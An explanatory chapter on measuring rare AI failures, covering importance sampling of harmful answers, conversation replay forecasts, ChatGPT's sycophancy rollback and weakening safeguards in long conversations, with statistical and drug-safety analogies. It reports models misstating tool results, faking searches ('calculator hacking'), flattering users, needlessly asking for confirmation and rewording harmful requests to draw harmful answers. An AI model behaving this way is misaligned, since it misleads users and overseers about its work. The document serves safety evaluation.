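To use this method on all harmful answers, a developer needs a good estimate of each query's elicitation probability, which takes more than a handful of answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed how much sampling only one answer per request can miss. They gave five small, openly available, safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark. The requests were plainly worded and contained no jailbreaks (wording designed to defeat a model's safeguards).

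The researchers first had the model answer each request once, always choosing the most probable next token. They then sampled 10,000 answers to each request at random. Another model, trained as a judge, scored the answers for harmfulness.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
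| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column counts the requests that drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples, so the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B does not mean that 74% of its answers were harmful. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after 1,000 samples. A developer who compared the two models on a few answers per request would have wrongly concluded that Llama-3.1-8B was safer against a persistent user.

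Mistakes by the judge could inflate these figures. If it wrongly marked 1 in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests sampled 10,000 times each, even if the model never misbehaved. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make errors.

The Olmo result suggests that false alarms by the judge are not the main explanation. If every harmful answer from Olmo were a false alarm, the judge's error rate would be about 1 in 50,000. At that rate, false alarms would account for about 18% of requests for any other model. The figure for Llama-3.1-8B was 74.0%, so false alarms could explain most of it only if the judge made more mistakes on Llama's answers. The results for Olmo and, to a lesser extent, Phi-4 are more open to doubt.

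### Sampling from a less safe model

Repeating every request 10,000 times took more than three million answers for each model, and even that is too few to measure the rarest outputs. Angell and colleagues therefore used importance sampling, a standard method that estimates a rare event's probability by sampling from a source in which the event is common and then correcting for the difference.

Their source was a modified copy of the model under test that refuses harmful requests less often. For each sampled answer x, they calculated the probability that the original model would write it, p(x), and the probability that the modified copy would, q(x). Let h(x) be 1 if the judge considers the answer harmful and 0 if not. With k sampled answers, the estimate is

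(1/k) × the sum over all k answers of [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

Suppose a model can give two harmful answers to a certain request. It gives the first with probability 0.00009 and the second with probability 0.00001, so its elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000. The modified copy gives each with probability 0.1. The weights p(x)/q(x) are 0.0009 for the first answer and 0.0001 for the second.

On average, 500 answers from the modified copy would include about 50 of each. The weighted sum is 50 × 0.0009 + 50 × 0.0001 = 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct value, 0.0001. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answers.

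The method can fail badly if the modified copy rarely gives an answer that the original model gives more often. Suppose there is a third harmful answer, which the original gives with probability 0.001 and the copy with probability 0.0001. This raises the true elicitation probability to 0.0011. But 500 samples from the copy would miss the third answer 95% of the time, and the estimate would still be about 0.0001, eleven times too low. If the answer did appear, its weight of 10 would make the estimate far too high. The estimate is right on average over many repetitions, but a developer usually makes only one estimate.

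To reduce this risk, the researchers kept the copy close to the original. They blended the two models' token probabilities and let the copy write only the start of an answer, which the original then finished. They tuned these settings on a tenth of the requests and applied them to the rest.

Importance sampling matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. But the direct estimates used to check it are rough for rare events. If 10 of 10,000 answers are harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000. The comparison also left out requests for which 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful answer. Some of the reported probabilities are as low as 5 in a trillion, too low to confirm by direct sampling.

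The method also worked on ordinary questions that risked sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or invented facts, though the researchers tested only 20 leading questions for each risk. It helped most when the unwanted answers were rarest.

### How much the wording matters

An accurate estimate for one query may not hold for a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues used another model, Grok-3, to reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat any safeguards. The elicitation probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

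Picking the highest of 25 estimates could exaggerate the effect of rewording, since some estimates will be high by chance. To check, the researchers drew 100 new answers to each of 100 original requests and to the version of each that had the highest estimate. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer was 11% with the original wording and 61% with the selected versions. Wording therefore affects the risk of a harmful answer, much as taking gemfibrozil affected the risk from cerivastatin, and many users may happen to choose a risky phrasing.

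They then tested whether estimates for some requests could predict the risk from others. They randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests to a test set and treated the rest as unseen. If F is the share of test requests with an elicitation probability of at most t, the chance that at least one of n new requests has a probability above t is 1 − Fⁿ. The predictions were close to the results.

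This was a fairly easy test. If the researchers assigned each reworded request separately, as their description suggests, nearly every original request had versions in both sets. The formula also predicts no chance of exceeding the highest probability in the test set, because F is 1 there. The line used by Jones and colleagues can extend past that maximum, and Angell and colleagues suggest using their own more accurate estimates in that method.

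Both methods depend on the test queries resembling those the model will receive in use. Jones and colleagues drew both sets from the same pool and did not study what happens when they differ. They note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model, and that users may put a more capable model to new uses. Angell and colleagues used a fixed list of harmful requests, which is not a sample of what people ask. More samples do not make up for queries missing from the test, just as more patients do not make up for excluding those at risk from a drug trial. Angell and colleagues' method also requires access to a model's internal workings, and they did not test it on models that reason before answering or on multi-turn conversations.

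### Replaying real conversations

Realistic queries can be taken from users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, removed identifying information, and cut each one off after a user's message. A new model then wrote the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the rate of each kind became the forecast for the new model. After release, the researchers graded real conversations with the new model the same way and compared the rates.

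The study covered four models in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. It included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts and conversations with attached files. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are the most informative because the researchers fixed them before looking at the results, whereas they made the forecasts for earlier models in retrospect. They registered a first set for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release, then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had seen the outcomes.

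The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 replies, beside the observed rate for the previous model, GPT-5.2.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Assisting violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
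| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting information it had reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using a browser as a calculator while claiming to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for tool results was the clearest success. The rate more than tripled between the two models, and the replayed conversations predicted this increase almost exactly. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times across all the releases it studied, with the largest errors roughly ten times bigger.

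For GPT-5.4, the forecast was too low in 12 of the 20 categories, too high in 7 and equal to the observed rate in 1. All five errors larger than a factor of two were underestimates, so a developer relying on these forecasts would have been too optimistic about those categories.

The worst forecast was off by a factor of 21. It was for what the researchers call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. To find the cause, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and the users were the same, any remaining difference had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors came from this source, and the researchers suspect that their software for generating replies differed from the version used in ChatGPT. They estimate that without this problem the largest error would have been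 a factor of about 2.5. They say they have since fixed it, but they have not yet published a forecast that shows the improvement.

### Whether replay beats simpler forecasts

The researchers compared replay with two simpler methods, including OpenAI's existing test on difficult prompts, which are real user messages that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Across three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the difficult-prompt test predicted 7 (54%). Three of that test's six failures were for extremist content, where it found no unsafe replies from any model and so could not predict a change.

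The other method was to assume that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. Replay was more accurate than this in 11 of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Without calculator hacking, the two methods would have scored nearly the same.

Williams and colleagues point out that replay did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the ones a developer most needs to know about. But nobody can tell before release which rates will change, so a developer could not use this result to decide when to trust replay. Replay is still useful because it can predict a change, which last year's rate cannot.

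The researchers also corrected two errors after seeing the outcomes, one in the forecasts from difficult prompts and one in a figure for the previous model. Both corrections made replay look worse, and the researchers caution against treating its remaining advantage over the difficult prompts (p = 0.047) as confirmed.

Outside auditors have no access to private conversations, so the researchers repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. With the older conversations, the researchers could still identify the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

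Replay is harder when a model acts as an agent, editing files or sending requests over a network. An unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. The researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When the imitating model had access to the original session and a copy of the code, a model asked to pick out the real session did no better than chance. The researchers used this method to forecast misbehaviour by GPT-5.5, but did not report observed rates to compare with the forecasts.

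### Failures too rare to replay

Replay uses realistic queries, which also makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested, but it can still miss rare failures. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a one in ten chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

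Finding a new kind of misbehaviour takes more than one case, as it does with a new side effect. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated search would reliably notice a new type only if it appeared at least ten times. The search found no new type in 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations examined after release, and on that assumption they ruled out new types more common than about 1 in 35,000. The rule of three would have given a limit of 1 in 233,000, but only if the search could recognise a single case. In a retrospective test on GPT-5.1, the search found calculator hacking, the only new type the researchers knew of in the models they studied, so there is little evidence of how many others it might miss.

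Williams and colleagues suggest combining replay with the reweighting used in importance sampling. Suppose 1% of conversations are risky, meaning the model fails once in 100,000 replies, and it never fails in the rest. The overall failure rate is 1 in 10 million, so a random replay of a million conversations would contain 0.1 failures on average. If half the replayed conversations were risky, the average would be five. Each failure would be given a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and 5 × 0.02 divided by a million gives the correct rate of 1 in 10 million.

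As with testing cerivastatin in patients on gemfibrozil, researchers can use a smaller sample only if they know where the risk lies. The method also requires that past users had some conversations of the risky kind. If a new model can do something its predecessor could not, people may ask it for things that appear in no earlier conversation.

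## ChatGPT failures found after release

OpenAI has described two serious ChatGPT failures found after release. In April 2025 an update made the chatbot excessively agreeable, which none of OpenAI's release tests measured. Four months later the company acknowledged that safeguards for people in distress could weaken during long conversations, which short tests do not reproduce. Most of the evidence on both failures comes from OpenAI, and outsiders cannot check its internal results.

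### An update that flattered its users

About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In the year after launching GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot, OpenAI made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. Each update involved reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

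The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal can reward sycophancy.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives an early assessment that several changes combined to cause the sycophancy, including a new reward signal, better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

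OpenAI had put the update through its usual checks before release.

| Check | What it measured | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality, usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, and answers on topics such as suicide and health | Did not block the launch |
| A/B test (a trial in which some users get the new version) | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |
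| Hands-on testing by staff | Experts' impressions | Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but had no release test for it. The user trial was a poor substitute because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, which had also been used to train the model. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well in a trial that measures approval.

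OpenAI's tests were designed to measure something other than sycophancy, just as rofecoxib's largest early trial was designed to study stomach damage. Unlike with rare harms, the number of test answers was probably not the obstacle. If the old version gave sycophantic answers to 10% of requests for advice and the new one to 20%, grading about 200 answers from each would usually reveal the difference, by the formula used for heart attack rates. These percentages are invented because OpenAI published no such rates.

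People's use of ChatGPT had also changed. OpenAI said that many more people were seeking deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus of its safety work. An agreeable answer can do much more harm to someone deciding whether to act on a delusion than to someone drafting a birthday message.

### The rollback and the new rules

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. That night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

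This was much faster than any of the drug withdrawals. Every user received the same update within about a day and could see its behaviour on the screen, so nobody had to collect medical records or wait for a disease to develop. But users noticed the behaviour, which is easier to detect than its consequences. Someone who quit a job or stopped speaking to a relative after bad advice might never connect the decision with ChatGPT, and OpenAI did not estimate in either of its accounts how many people acted on such answers.

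In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This may help explain why the trial was favourable but the reaction after release was not. Flattery may please someone the first time but irritate them by the tenth, and a rating of one answer would not capture that change.

OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' unease and later called this "the wrong call". It promised several changes:

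- It would consider personality, deception, reliability and invented facts as possible reasons to block a launch, even if user trials looked good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to the release process and improve what its user trials measure.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.
- It would announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

The new tests address the specific gap. Giving more weight to testers' impressions could catch traits that no test covers. But OpenAI has not said how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless, so nobody can tell how many useful updates the policy would delay. Volunteers will help less if they are people who like trying new versions.

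A similar gap remained when GPT-5 became the default model in August. OpenAI had said in May that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. In October it built tests for emotional reliance and for conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, and ran them on the August version of the model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that only 51% and 27% of the answers, respectively, were acceptable. The tests used deliberately hard cases, so these results do not show how often the model fails in ordinary use. OpenAI had measured some behaviour of this kind earlier, since it said in August that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer undesirable answers in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o.

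### Safeguards that weaken as a conversation grows

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) reported that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew longer. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicidal intent, then give an answer that broke its own rules many messages later. The post followed what OpenAI called "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. In an earlier post, OpenAI had admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

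A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. A test that sends one message and grades one answer therefore measures only how the model responds at the start of a conversation. The overall failure rate can be low even if the failure rate in long conversations with someone in crisis is much higher.

Suppose a model's replies to distressed users are unsafe once in 100,000 times during the first fifty replies of a conversation and once in 1,000 after that. A test with 3,000 conversations of ten replies each would have a 26% chance of recording a failure. A test with sixty conversations of 100 replies each would have a 95% chance, with a fifth as many replies in total. The test with short conversations would miss most of the risk because most of the risk comes later in a conversation, just as one-year trials of natalizumab would miss most cases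 of PML.

OpenAI called short exchanges "common" but did not say how many conversations run long. The share also depends on whether one counts conversations or replies. If one conversation in 100 had 100 replies and the others had five each, long conversations would make up 1% of conversations but 17% of replies. People in crisis may also talk for longer than other users. Without knowing how long distressed users' conversations run, outsiders cannot convert a failure rate in long conversations into a number of people affected.

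### How OpenAI tested later versions

OpenAI first tried to limit the problem by changing which model answered. On 2 September 2025, it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. On 3 October it updated the default model, after working with more than 170 mental health clinicians.

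Later test results suggest that retraining helped more than rerouting. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5's reasoning version answered 47% of the hard mental health cases acceptably. On this version of the test, the August default model scored 25% and the October default scored 94%. If the router used the ordinary reasoning version, it was sending people in distress to a model that failed more than half of these cases.

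OpenAI measured the October improvement in three ways and got quite different results. The table shows how much undesirable answers fell. The first column is calculated from the test scores. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o instead of the August version of GPT-5.

| Topic | Automated test on hard cases | Estimate from real use | Clinicians' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 89% | 65% | 39% |
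| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% | about 80% | 42% |

The automated test probably overstates the improvement somewhat. OpenAI built it around cases that its existing models handled badly, so a changed model could improve more on those cases than on others. The clinicians' ratings are also uncertain, because clinicians reviewing the same answer agreed on whether it was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

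None of these three measures isolates the effect of conversation length. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company's latest models were more than 95% reliable on a new set of long conversations, based on real situations in which failure was likely. By November, OpenAI's offline tests for sensitive topics typically used very long conversations that already contained bad answers from older models. These tests show whether a new model can recover after a conversation has gone wrong, but not whether it would have let the conversation go wrong.

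Replay has the same limitation. Williams and colleagues sampled user messages at random, so long conversations were well represented (one with 100 user messages was twenty times as likely to appear as one with five). But the new model wrote only one reply, following earlier replies from the old model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts, but it might for rare crises that develop over dozens of messages.

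In early 2026 OpenAI began testing its models with a second model that plays a difficult user. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the simulated user responds to what the tested model says, so the conversation can develop in different directions. A grader checks every reply instead of only the last one. The table shows the share of replies that broke OpenAI's policies, calculated from the scores in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026).

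| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1.6% | 1.3% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.4% | 3.5% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 1.9% | 1.2% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 0.9% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 1.9% | 3.9% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 2.3% | 3.5% | 8.9% |

In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol gave bad replies about self-harm about three times as often as the June model it replaced, a statistically significant increase. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable answers when it tried the model on real users. It released the model on 6 August 2026 and said it would investigate why the two results differed. The new model still did better on the test than the version in use in May.

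The release is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 2025 promise to block launches based on indirect measurements even when user trials look good. Trials with real users are more realistic than simulations, but they are poor at detecting rare failures. In November 2025, OpenAI said its A/B tests gave imprecise results on sensitive conversations because undesirable answers were so rare and the trials so small.

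OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages, or about 100 in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If an old model answered 5% of these badly and a new one 10%, a trial of a million messages for each would produce about five bad answers from the old model and ten from the new one. But if the models were equally safe and gave 15 bad answers in total, the new one would give ten or more of them about 15% of the time by chance, so trials of this size could easily miss a doubling in the rate of bad answers.

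In the simulated test, the share of bad emotional reliance replies rose from 1.1% to 3.9%, but OpenAI did not find the increase statistically significant, which suggests that the test contains fairly few independent conversations. An average over replies also does not show how failures are distributed across conversations. A 10% failure rate could mean one bad reply in every ten-reply conversation, or only bad replies in one conversation out of ten.

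OpenAI has since extended its tests to risks that can't be seen in any single message. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes, called safety summaries, that carry relevant warnings between conversations for a limited time. After updates to the model's training, safe responses improved by 50% in long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm and by 16% in those about harming others. Across separate conversations, the improvements were 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

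OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the current flagship model made significant gains on tests using conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intention is clear only from the wider context. These tests come much closer to the long conversations OpenAI described in August 2025, but they are deliberately difficult, so they do not show how often the model fails in real use.

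### How many users show signs of distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how often people in distress use ChatGPT. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that about 800 million people used it each week at the time. The table shows OpenAI's percentages multiplied by that number.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible emergency involving psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
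| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The message figure for suicide covers a broader category that includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The three groups of users overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once. Multiplying a weekly figure by 52 would not give a yearly total, because some people may show signs in many weeks.

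Small classification errors can greatly change these estimates. OpenAI compared the problem to testing for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 200,000 users have signs of psychosis or mania. If OpenAI's system caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 0.05% of all other users, it would flag 560,000 people, 400,000 of them by mistake. It would flag the same number if 1.12 million users had such signs and it caught half of them with no false alarms. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

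Even a perfect count of users in distress would not show how much of that distress ChatGPT caused. People have suicidal thoughts and psychotic episodes without using a chatbot, and some may turn to ChatGPT because they are already in distress. In drug safety terms, these cases are adverse events, not established adverse reactions.

OpenAI gave no background rate for comparable people who do not use ChatGPT, so the figure of 1.2 million users is consistent with the chatbot raising the risk of suicidal planning, lowering it, or having no effect. General population surveys would not be a clean comparison, because everyone who takes them is asked about suicidal thoughts, whereas OpenAI can detect such thoughts only in people who mention them to ChatGPT.

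### Whether ChatGPT raises the risk

OpenAI's later accounts focus on improving ChatGPT's answers. The company estimated that its October update reduced undesirable answers in real use by 65% to 80%. This does not mean that suicides or psychotic episodes fell by as much, because an answer can break OpenAI's rules without harming anyone, and a person can come to harm after receiving acceptable answers. The company's posts of February and May 2026 describe new tests and safeguards but do not estimate whether using ChatGPT makes such emergencies more likely.

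Outside researchers would face the same problem as the rofecoxib studies, in which doctors did not prescribe the drug at random. Mania can keep a person awake and talking all night, so heavy chatbot use could be a symptom of an episode as well as a cause. A simple comparison of heavy and light users might show a strong association with mania even if the chatbot had no effect. Researchers would need to know who was unwell before the heavy use began.

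Individual cases cannot supply the missing rate either. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that a court had combined a number of mental health lawsuits involving ChatGPT into one proceeding in California, and that lawyers planned to file more. The company asked people to reserve judgment until the facts emerged. A court can examine what ChatGPT told one person and what that person did next. But even if incident-reporting rules eventually produced a complete count of cases, as they might, researchers would need to compare it with the number expected by coincidence. Lawsuits may still give outside researchers internal evidence that companies have not published, as litigation over rofecoxib and cerivastatin did.

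OpenAI could investigate part of the question through its A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different models. If 0.15% of users of the old model showed signs of suicidal planning in a given week, and the new model raised this to 0.18%, a trial would need about 290,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each group would be less than 0.04% of the October 2025 user base, though a drug trial of that size would be enormous.

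Such a trial would compare one model with another, so it could not show whether using ChatGPT is riskier than not using it. Its results could also be misleading. If people found the new model easier to confide in, more of them might mention suicidal thoughts they already had, and the safer model could appear more dangerous. Researchers could check this by following people's health outside the chatbot, with their consent, but this would require a larger trial because emergencies are rarer than signs of distress in conversations.

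## What counts as exposure for an AI system

A drug trial counts patients, and the rule of three treats each patient as an independent trial. AI developers have no equally obvious unit. They usually count prompts answered, but the replies within one conversation depend on each other, and a model acting as an agent may take hundreds of actions to fulfil one request. If a developer runs 1,000 agent tasks of 300 actions each and sees no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 1 in 333 per task or 1 in 100,000 per action. Counting tasks is safer because the actions within a task share the same instructions and goal, so they are not independent. Drug investigators count patients instead of doses for the same reason.

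### Copies of a model share their flaws

Patients differ in their genes, their illnesses and the other medicines they take, and each patient's body reacts separately. All copies of a language model run on the same weights, the numbers set by training, so they share the same flaws. Whether a flaw appears depends on the prompt and on the random choice of words. If a developer tests a million nearly identical prompts, most of them add very little information.

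Statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be as informative as the data in hand. Suppose n tests fall into groups of m similar prompts. Let ρ, the intraclass correlation, measure how alike the outcomes within a group are, from 0 (no more alike than outcomes from different groups) to 1 (identical). The effective sample size is

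n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose a developer writes 100 scenarios, rewords each in 100 ways, and runs all 10,000 prompts without a failure. The table gives the effective number of tests for several values of ρ, both for this run and for a larger one with 10,000 rewordings of each scenario.

| ρ | Effective tests from 10,000 prompts | Ceiling on the failure rate | Effective tests from 1,000,000 prompts |
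|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 5,025 | 1 in 1,675 | 9,902 |
| 0.1 | 917 | 1 in 306 | 999 |
| 0.5 | 198 | 1 in 66 | 200 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 in 33 | 100 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the extra 990,000 prompts are worth two more independent tests. Writing another hundred scenarios would double the effective number.

A test record with no failures can't be used to estimate the correlation ρ, because every outcome in it is the same. The developer has to estimate ρ from other data, such as results from an earlier model that failed on some prompts. The experiments by Angell and colleagues suggest that testing reworded versions of a harmful request counts for more than it would if ρ were near 1, since rewording often changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

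Shared flaws also make failures arrive in bursts. Suppose two systems each handle 10 million uses a day and fail on average once in a million uses. The first fails at random, about ten times a day. The second fails only when users ask about a certain kind of news event, which happens on one day in a hundred, and on that day it fails a thousand times. A week's pilot release, with 70 million uses, would almost certainly reveal the first system's failures. It would miss the second system's flaw about 93% of the time, and the rule of three would then give an upper limit of 1 in 23 million on the failure rate, when the true average is 1 in a million.

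The same property helps once someone has found a failure, because a developer can reproduce the failure on any copy, correct the model, and replace every copy at once. By contrast, doctors who recognised that natalizumab could cause a brain infection still had to work out which of their patients were at risk.

### How far a clean record should change belief

The rule of three gives an upper bound on a rate, but a developer or regulator often wants to know how much a long record without failures should increase their confidence in a system. Answering that requires comparing explicit alternatives.

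Suppose that a system either never fails, or fails every time a certain condition holds, and that the condition arises in a fraction q of uses. If the system never fails, the chance of n clean uses is 1. If it has the flaw, the chance is (1 − q)^n, which for small q is very nearly e^(−nq). By Bayes' rule, the odds that the flaw exists after the record are

odds before the record × e^(−nq)

The table is for a condition that arises once in a million uses. The last two columns start from a 50% and a 10% probability, respectively, that the flaw exists.

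| Clean uses | Odds multiplied by | Probability of the flaw, from 50% | Probability of the flaw, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.999 | just under 50% | just under 10% |
| 100,000 | 0.905 | 47.5% | 9.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.368 | 26.9% | 3.9% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.050 | 4.7% | 0.6% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.00005 | 0.005% | 0.0005% |

A drug trial with a hundred thousand patients would be enormous, but a hundred thousand uses without a failure reduce the odds that an AI system has a one-in-a-million flaw by only about 10%. Three million such uses reduce them by 95%. A service that answers a billion requests a day receives three million in a little over four minutes, so a popular product could quickly gather strong evidence against such a flaw.

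The calculation assumes that the condition arises in the record at rate q. If it never arises, the record will be clean whether or not the flaw exists, so even billions of uses do not change the odds that it does. The condition might be a date that has not yet come or a tool that nobody has connected to the model. Cerivastatin's trials had the same defect because they excluded patients who took gemfibrozil.

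Someone also has to notice the failures. If monitoring catches a fraction d of them, the multiplier becomes e^(−nqd). With d at one tenth, three million uses with no detected failure count as only 300,000 and reduce the odds by 26%. A period without complaints is therefore weak evidence about harms that users would not recognise, such as bad advice that sounds sensible.

Gathering the evidence this way also risks harm. If the flaw exists, three million uses would include three failures on average. That may be acceptable if the failures are wrong answers about train times, but a developer would not want to learn about a catastrophic failure by letting it happen.

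### Choosing a prior when nothing has gone wrong

The starting probabilities in that table, 50% and 10%, are priors, or beliefs held before seeing the data. Reasonable people with different priors reach similar conclusions when the data include many failures, but may not when there are none. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) give a medical example in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. An old contrast agent, a substance that makes tissues visible on a scan, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has been given to 167 patients, and none has had a serious reaction.

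The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. A Bayesian analyst starts with a distribution of beliefs about the rate p and updates it. The standard choice is a beta distribution with parameters a and b, which can be read as having already seen a reactions among a + b patients. After n more patients without a reaction, the parameters become a and b + n, so the mean estimate of the rate is a/(a + b + n).

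Analysts who want to keep their own opinions out of the estimate use one of several "noninformative" priors. The uniform prior (a = b = 1) gives a 95% upper limit of 1.8% after the 167 patients, almost the same as the rule of three. Another common choice (a = b = 0.5) gives about 1.1%. As a and b shrink towards zero, so does the limit. Winkler and colleagues point out that all these priors put half their weight on rates above 50%, which is implausible for a contrast agent.

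They recommend basing the prior on what is already known. In their example, the analyst expects the new agent to be about as risky as the old one and is 95% sure its rate is below 0.75%. The matching beta distribution has a = 0.042 and b = 27.96. After the 167 patients with no events, the mean estimate is 0.022% and the 95% upper limit is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three upper limit.

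Their fitted prior implies, before any data, a roughly two-in-three chance that the new agent causes a reaction in fewer than one patient in a million. An analyst who expects the new agent to resemble the old one probably doesn't believe that. An average and a 95% limit are not enough to specify a belief about rare events, because very different distributions can share both.

The next table applies three priors to a language model. The informed prior assumes that the previous version failed once in 100,000 uses and gives that record half weight, counting it as half a failure in 50,000 uses. Each entry is the expected number of failures in the next million uses.

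| Prior | Before testing | After 1,000 clean uses | After 1,000,000 clean uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (a = b = 1) | 500,000 | 998 | 1.0 |
| a = b = 0.5 | 500,000 | 500 | 0.5 |
| Informed by the previous version | 10 | 9.8 | 0.5 |

After 1,000 clean tests, the forecasts differ by a factor of 100. The informed forecast has barely changed, so in practice it still reflects the old version's record. After a million clean uses, the forecasts are within a factor of about two. With an evaluation set of ordinary size, the forecast therefore depends mostly on the prior, and a developer who reports only "no failures in 1,000 tests" leaves out the most important assumption.

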